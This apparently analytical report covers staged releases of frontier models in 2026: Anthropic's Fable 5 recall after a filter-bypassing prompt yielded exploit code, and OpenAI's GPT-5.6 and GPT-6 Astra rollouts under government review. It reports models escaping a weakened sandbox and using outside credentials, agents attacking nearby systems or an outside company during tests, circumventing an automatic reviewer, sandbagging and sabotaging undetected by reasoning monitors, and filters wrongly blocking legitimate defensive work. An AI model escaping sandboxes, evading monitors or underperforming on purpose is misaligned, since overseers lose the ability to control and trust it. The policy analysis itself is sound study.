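| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the filters | Fable 5 made no progress | Real attackers would try to evade them |
| Public bug bounty, more than 1,000 hours | Nobody found a universal jailbreak | Narrower jailbreaks |
| Short test by AISI | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | What AISI would find with more time |
| Harmful single requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Fable 5 complied with none | Long conversations and new techniques |

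Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" a week after writing that it knew of no developer whose safeguards were strong enough. It had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, but it had not published a threshold, so outsiders could not tell which result had changed its mind.

Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past such a filter can get help with ordinary defensive work, but would have to get much further to get help writing exploits. The drawback is that programmers and security staff get a weaker model for legitimate tasks.

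Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, but it hoped to detect them before anyone used them on a large scale. To help with this, it required all traffic on models of this class to be stored for 30 days, including traffic from businesses whose data was normally deleted at once.

Anthropic's reasoning on biology relied more on caution. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest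 trait to predict in this setting, so the test is far from showing that the model could help design a dangerous virus. Anthropic still sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Subscribers had a separate schedule because server capacity was limited. Customers who paid by use had full access from the first day. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, and would then have to buy credits. Anthropic described the model's return to their plans as conditional on a milestone, having enough server capacity.

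### The order of 12 June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic suspends both for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

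Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The firm called it the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

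CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply at once only by shutting everyone out. A company can often tell which country a customer is connecting from, but that doesn't establish the customer's nationality.

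### The dispute over Amazon's report

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had worked out which report prompted the order. It described the flaws as few, minor and already known. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June.

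Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by tricking Fable 5 into doing this work.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report did no special harm, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. Weak models can also find easy flaws, so a comparison on easy flaws can't show whether the technique would have given users access to Fable 5's greater skill on hard ones. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to this class of models, but its published comparison covered only the flaws described in Amazon's report.

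An official could also reasonably care more about whether the filters worked than about what had got past them so far. By Anthropic's own argument, Fable 5 was safe to sell only because of its filters. The UK's testers had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and a narrow one three days after launch might have looked like a sign that worse ones would follow.

But Anthropic had said at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, and it argued that every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow ones. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, developers could hardly release any new models. The order also fitted the problem badly, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access. Anthropic said that the order affected none of its other models, so foreign members of Glasswing presumably kept access to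 Mythos Preview, which was nearly as capable as Mythos 5.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the recall. Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but it did not publish their results. If CAISI held this view of the original safeguards, the evidence for a recall was weak.

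### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers it misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques. If each attempt at this one had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so Anthropic still has to notice people who keep trying.

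The new classifier was meant to block the reported behaviour, which Anthropic had argued was ordinary defensive work. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which disrupted customers' work.

Anthropic did not say whether officials had demanded a particular success rate before lifting the order. It also made promises to the government that may have mattered as much as the classifier. It would give officials access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic presented these promises partly as a continuation of its work on an executive order of 2 June about advanced AI.

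The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposed four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
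- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on capability gain and breadth. The other two scores are unclear from that account. With a shared scale, Anthropic and the government would at least have been arguing about the same things, but it would not have settled the dispute, since the government might have disagreed about the scores.

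### How the recall worked and what customers lost

Anthropic hosted both versions, so it could announce the shutdown the day the order arrived. Restoring access took 14 days for the first Mythos 5 users and 19 days for the public.

A government department used its export powers to reverse this stage of the release, although Anthropic had judged the model safe to keep selling. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Without one, neither Anthropic nor its customers could know in advance what kind of finding would trigger a recall or what would end it.

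Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few of them had probably come to depend on it. A recall six months later would have been much more disruptive, which is a practical reason to find serious faults early in a release.

Subscribers lost ten of the 14 days of Fable 5 that Anthropic had promised them at no extra cost. When the model returned, they could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that the model returned on 1 July to the platforms that Anthropic controlled. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

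The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the model, because the approved organisations were American and already vetted by Anthropic. This was bad for defenders in other countries. Anthropic had extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries on 2 June, but when it released the next version in September, only some US organisations could use the less restricted form.

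A more selective recall would have needed preparation. A developer that thinks it may have to remove one group of users needs to know who is in that group before the order comes. It would have to check the identity of everyone who uses the public version, which would reduce customers' privacy and deter some of them.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the two-version design for the successors. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

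| Version | Who could use Mythos | Change in Fable's blocks, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1, 1 September | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists at a set of US organisations | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session than Fable 5 |
| 5.2, 9 November | Vetted organisations, which can apply through a cybersecurity or a life sciences programme | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% fewer in biology) |

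The two cybersecurity figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers the coding tool Claude Code and the second, from early testing, also covers two other products. If they were directly comparable, Fable 5.2 would block about 16% as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

They also don't show how much more accurate the filters became. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% in one place as a fall in false positives, meaning harmless requests that the filters wrongly block, and in another as a fall in all interventions. Part of the fall came from Anthropic changing its rules to let the public use Fable to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. The baseline was "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably included the classifier added after the recall. If so, some of the improvement only removed the extra false positives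 that classifier had caused.

Anthropic's clearest figure on wrongly blocked requests is that, by September, its filters were blocking harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than at Fable 5's launch. Questions about research and development in the life sciences still went to an Opus model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the fall in blocks for version 5.2, along with Anthropic's claim that the safeguards were as robust as before. A count of blocks can't confirm that claim, because weaker filters would also block fewer requests.

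Anthropic relaxed another safeguard before its replacement was ready. In June, it had said it needed 30 days of stored traffic to detect complex attacks. Business customers objected, and in September it announced a system that would run the same monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud. Until that system arrived, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. These were presumably established companies that posed less risk than anonymous users, but anyone who stole an employee's login would also have benefited from the exemption.

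Fable's filters control what users can ask for, but they do little about a model that misbehaves on its own. Before releasing version 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

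By November, the division between public and vetted users no longer depended on one unusually capable model. In a test of rediscovering known software flaws, the everyday model Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, compared with 78.3% for the earlier Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, though Mediasat notes that Anthropic's other evaluations put it roughly level with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and future models as well as on Mythos. The public has gained some functions since June, such as finding software flaws, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives no date or criterion for opening the rest to users outside the verification programmes.

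## GPT-5.6: first customers cleared by the US government

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. The company started with a small group because the US government had asked it to, and officials had a say in who the first customers were. Anthropic, by contrast, had itself picked the first members of Project Glasswing.

### How the first customers got access

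GPT-5.6 came in three versions. Sol was the most capable, Terra was for everyday work, and Luna was the fastest and cheapest. During the preview, partners could use them through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company showed government officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At their request, it was starting with a few trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording doesn't make clear whether officials could turn a customer down.

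News reports described a stronger government role. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear customers before they got access, and that in practice OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Some of this is second-hand, but if OpenAI left out anyone the government objected to, the feedback had the same effect on those customers as a formal denial.

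OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, and legally it may have been. But the Commerce Department had just shown, with its order against Anthropic, that it could take a company's best models off the market in an afternoon, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20 and notes that OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were. Anthropic had named its 11 launch partners, so outsiders could see that most of them maintained widely used software or defended networks. Nobody outside the process can tell whether GPT-5.6 went first to similar defenders or to large customers with good connections in Washington.

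The preview also covered Terra and Luna, although OpenAI described Terra as roughly level with GPT-5.5, an earlier model. OpenAI gave no separate explanation for restricting these two weaker versions. It reported that all three versions became much better at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason, which is a possible reason for restricting them together.

### The executive order of 2 June

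President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI 24 days before the preview. News reports often summarise it as giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before public release. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is different in a way that matters for staging. It provides for a voluntary framework with three parts:

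1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside stage. The order does not set a length for the partner stage or a condition for ending it, and it does not mention a public release date. A developer that used the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview like OpenAI's would release the model publicly 43 days after handing it over.

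Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered in consultation with other officials, using classified tests and a threshold that the agencies were to set.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Officials still keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic.

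Agencies had 60 days to produce the threshold and the framework, and GPT-5.6 was ready well before then.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens the preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 8 July | The government clears the public release, by Techopedia's count of 12 days |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 1 August | Deadline for the threshold and the framework |

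By 26 June the government had not announced a threshold, an agreed procedure or any criteria for choosing trusted partners. OpenAI could not have followed the order's timetable in full, because giving officials 30 days before the preview would have meant handing over the model on 27 May, six days before the order existed. OpenAI and the government in effect improvised the third part of the framework, the joint selection of partners. OpenAI said it hoped to help develop a repeatable process for later models.

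### OpenAI's safety case

OpenAI argued for releasing GPT-5.6 on the grounds that the model was not capable enough to reach Critical, the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity, and that the safeguards would block most of the harmful things it could do.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source code beneath Google's Chrome browser. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit. On its own, it did not produce a working full-chain exploit, an attack that combines the steps needed to get through all of a browser's defences. OpenAI qualified this result with "under the conditions tested", which matters because an attacker might give the model more time, better tools or help from a human expert.

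This result can't be compared directly with the 181 Firefox exploits Claude Mythos Preview wrote, because those did not have to get through all of the browser's defences. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while using about a third as many output tokens. If Sol was that close to a model Anthropic would not offer to the public, the case for selling GPT-5.6 widely depended heavily on its safeguards.

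Those safeguards worked in layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers checked its output as it was written. If a classifier flagged a high-risk answer, the system could pause while a larger model checked the conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. OpenAI could also review an account's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher asking similar questions for a legitimate reason.

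OpenAI tested the safeguards by using its own models to search for universal jailbreaks. The search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or about 29 days on a thousand of them. It could try many more kinds of attack than people could, while human testers from outside the company looked for creative attacks it might miss.

The 700,000 hours measure the effort spent on the search, which is reassuring only if readers know what the search found. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many universal jailbreaks the search had found, how many the company had fixed, or how long a skilled attacker would now need to find another. Anthropic had at least reported that Fable 5's bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak.

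OpenAI also tested how well the models could control their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before an answer. A model that could do this well might hide its intentions from anyone monitoring that reasoning. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, Sol's control rate was 1.3% at 5,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Although the rate had roughly tripled, OpenAI counted it in the model's favour because it was still low.

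In the same announcement, OpenAI attributed the limited preview to both the government's request and its own caution. It said that benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model, and that this uncertainty was a reason for a phased release. The two explanations are compatible, but they make it hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the request.

### What changed in 13 days

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still work normally when safeguards blocked or slowed some of their requests, and it planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks. Outside experts would also keep attacking the safeguards, for another two weeks according to Roytburg and Nolan. A small group of vetted organisations was well suited to showing how the safeguards affected legitimate work, since they could complain directly when a filter got in their way. They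 were a poor sample for measuring misuse, because officials had cleared them for being unlikely to misuse the model.

It is unclear whether anything learned in those 13 days changed the model or its safeguards. OpenAI's safety reports for the preview and the public release both give a figure of more than 700,000 GPU hours for automated search, and they describe the testing in nearly the same words. The main difference is that testing "during the preview period" became testing "during deployment". This suggests that OpenAI did most of the automated search before 26 June, although "more than 700,000" could include some additional hours. It is little evidence about the human testing.

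OpenAI announced some restrictions on access at the public launch. IT Brief UK reports that members of OpenAI's cyber programme would need hardware-backed passkeys, which are logins tied to a physical device, to keep using its most cyber-focused models. OpenAI was also taking further steps to restrict access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. The passkeys make it harder for a thief to use a vetted researcher's account, and the other steps fit the government's concern about who had the model. These measures could have come from the preview or the talks with officials, but OpenAI could equally have planned them beforehand.

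The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the public release came the day after the government's reported clearance and about when the extra human testing was due to finish. If the tests determined the date, OpenAI was making release depend on evidence, although it had not published which results would have kept the model back. If the clearance determined the date, outsiders can't tell whether officials consented because of strong evidence or for political reasons, since officials published no test result or standard.

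A later stage was limited by server capacity, not by the government. OpenAI planned to offer a much faster version of Sol in July, running on Cerebras chips, and said that only selected customers would get it at first, while it added servers.

### Delay, deferral or staggered release

Some news outlets called the events of 26 June a deferral and others a launch, because they were writing about different groups of people. In a single article, Roytburg and Nolan wrote both that OpenAI was "staggering" the release and that the government's concerns had held the model back from general release. The title *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* suggests that the model was somewhere between released and unreleased.

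The preview was a stage of the release for the 20 or so partners, whose reports could still affect what the public received. For ordinary ChatGPT subscribers it was a delay, with no announced date beyond "the coming weeks". Customers in countries where OpenAI restricted access after 9 July had no promise of a later stage.

How long the government's request delayed public access depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. If OpenAI had intended to launch for everyone on 26 June, the delay was 13 days. Lutnick's reported warning to Altman against a public release makes this plausible, since it suggests Altman was considering one. But OpenAI might have run a short preview anyway, given its stated uncertainty about the model. In that case, the request mainly changed who got access first, and "delay" overstates its effect on everyone else.

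### The framework after August

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

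The White House had no plans to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details, and that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could qualify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

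This secrecy makes it very hard to tell which later models have gone through the framework. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but the framework was not yet finished. Even now, a statement that officials saw a model early would not show that it went through the framework, because the government also tests models under separate agreements. Before the June order, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that five leading developers, including OpenAI, had agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, access to models before release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

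The centre has since become a weaker source of public evidence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called CAISSI after the government adopted the term "super intelligence", may still do useful tests in private, but customers cannot use the results to judge a release.

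On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts this "self-policing" with the June order, under which the government would examine models itself. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are to monitor the safety of models, which is separate from choosing a new model's first customers.

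### Should the government choose the first users?

The administration's case is based on security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure among the order's aims, alongside keeping the United States ahead in AI. Officials worried that criminals or hostile states would get the newest models' cyber abilities. They also have information that a developer lacks, such as intelligence that a harmless-looking company is a front for a foreign government, so there is good reason to let them object to a customer on the list.

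It is less clear how much 13 days could improve security. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found through Glasswing took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, many flaws that partners found even on the first day of OpenAI's preview would still have been unpatched on 9 July. The preview could still have been useful for testing the safeguards.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to making it permanent. It argued that government control of access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI loses sales while most customers wait, but its point about defenders doesn't depend on its motives. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and few of them are likely to be among the first 20 customers. OpenAI did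 not oppose federal testing itself, and by August it was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Other critics worried more about the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system informal licensing without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others and nobody could prove it. A rejected company could not rely on the executive order, which states that it creates no legal rights against the government.

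The government's decision to keep the framework private drew more complaints. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warning that Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) added that open-source developers had largely been left out when officials previewed the rules, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted them published. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the advantage wasn't limited to the largest companies, but start-ups that weren't invited couldn't prepare for tests they had never seen. The test questions could reasonably stay classified, because developers could train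 their models to do badly on them and attackers could learn what the government considers dangerous, but those reasons don't apply to the criteria for selecting customers.

Supporters of testing before release thought the order was too weak. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley wanted Congress to pass his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, also called for a law requiring federal review. Such a law could also address some of Iwry's and Ball's complaints if it set out criteria and a right of appeal, although Ball might well object to the extra government power.

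In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a more limited fix. She objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies would catch a mistake. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. An outside assessor would take extra time and money, and the government would still make the final decision. But a hospital network or a small security firm could at least use the published criteria to find out why it was not on the list.

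## GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4: limited access before wide sale

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google each gave their new flagship models to selected organisations before selling them widely. Paying customers could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within ten days of its first release. Google took about two weeks to widen access to each of its Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon. Both companies limited access at first partly because the models were good at breaking into software, but OpenAI also needed time to add computing capacity.

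### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before any model came close to its highest risk levels. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

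- find flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working zero-day exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so there is no patch for it.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met this threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39% on this test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

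Experts then tested Astra on well-defended software. It built an attack that, when a browser opened a web file, took over the browser, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because they are closer to what the definition describes. In OpenAI's tests before the June preview, GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a working full-chain browser exploit on its own.

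### The delay before Astra's launch

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed the model's launch for an unspecified time after the incident to add safeguards.

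OpenAI wanted to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra attacking something without being told to. It published several comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack nearby systems when its assigned hacking task was very hard or impossible | 56% in one post, 48% in the other | 0% |
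| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action | 0.29% | 0% |
| Behaved unsafely in computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour | 22% | 2.4% |

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the condition for release under its framework. This is an evidence condition, but the posts give no figure that Astra had to reach, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was enough, only that it is much better than 59%. Astra failed to refuse about one jailbreak request in 12, and OpenAI relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model let through. OpenAI also wrote on 1 September that it was testing the safeguards with a new wave of attacks, so it had judged them sufficient before that testing was over.

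OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought to spot unauthorised behaviour. However, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. In June, OpenAI had counted Sol's poor control of its reasoning in Sol's favour, so the change should count against Astra.

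OpenAI argued that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning needed for complex tasks. These points make the weaker monitoring less alarming, but the monitors are there for when the model's training fails, so good behaviour in other tests can't fully replace them.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra but published its findings on 28 September, more than two weeks after paying customers got the model, so those customers could not take the findings into account beforehand. OpenAI could have considered them in its decision if it had them by 3 September. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions the institute, so those posts do not show what results OpenAI had received before the launch.

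### From selected organisations to paying customers

On 3 September, OpenAI began giving Astra to what it called "a limited set of organizations". TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that these were vetted participants in Daybreak, the company's programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI said subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and developers who paid to use the model through the API would get it "over the coming days".

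An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the limited start would also let the company add computing capacity, because Astra was "a very large model". The following week, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work* that the model was available in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through the API. The first stage therefore lasted ten days at most.

OpenAI did not say it was waiting for any safety result during those days. It could have stopped the rollout if an early customer had found something alarming, but the only conditions it published for the wider sale were a rough date and the extra capacity. Most of the safety work it described took place during the delay, before any of these customers had the model.

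TechRadar reported that the staggered rollout frustrated users, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. His response makes commercial sense, but it also shows how hard it can be to extend a stage once customers expect it to last only a few days.

The launch version helped review code and patch flaws, but refused advanced tasks such as writing exploits to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI also ran misalignment monitoring whenever Astra used tools for a customer. If the monitor stopped a task, a ChatGPT user might be asked to review the action, while a task running through the API ended. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt harmless work and said it would keep adjusting the system after launch. Testing therefore continued during wide sale, with many more users than in the first stage.

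### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released the less restricted cyber functions on a separate schedule. Since August, it had offered approved defenders two tiers of Daybreak. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding flaws and analysing malware. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security work, including testing exploits.

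Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been struggling with models that refused their requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the first model for Daybreak Red, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing.

OpenAI first let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work and said access through Daybreak Blue would follow. In the launch post, it promised less restrictive safeguards "in the coming weeks". Ordinary subscribers were therefore due to get the restricted version before most defenders got the more useful one.

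This order reduces the number of people who could misuse an unrestricted model, but OpenAI's safeguards had to keep attackers out until defenders had access. If attackers found a jailbreak in September, they could use Astra's advanced abilities while a water company's security team was still waiting for permission to use them.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. Like Astra, it had a Critical rating. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI planned to give it to all approved Red customers over the coming weeks. Until then, they could all use GPT-5.6-Cyber.

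OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws.

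It is less clear how many of these flaws users were protected from when the model came out. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that the owners had patched them all. The Indian Express reported that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

OpenAI added identity checks and account security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. According to the same article, some security researchers objected to the limits on Daybreak Blue because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection is strongest for tasks that open models already do well, and weaker as an argument for giving more people GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says outperforms even Astra on most cyber tasks.

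| Start date in 2026 | Who gets access | What they get | Published condition for opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations | Astra with advanced cyber tasks blocked | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |
| Within ten days | Paying ChatGPT and API customers | Astra with the same tasks blocked | A rough date and more computing capacity |
| At launch | A small group of testers | Astra for advanced cyber work | OpenAI's choice of testers |
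| "In the coming weeks" | Approved Daybreak users | Astra with less restrictive safeguards | Approval and a rough date |
| 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's choice of customers |
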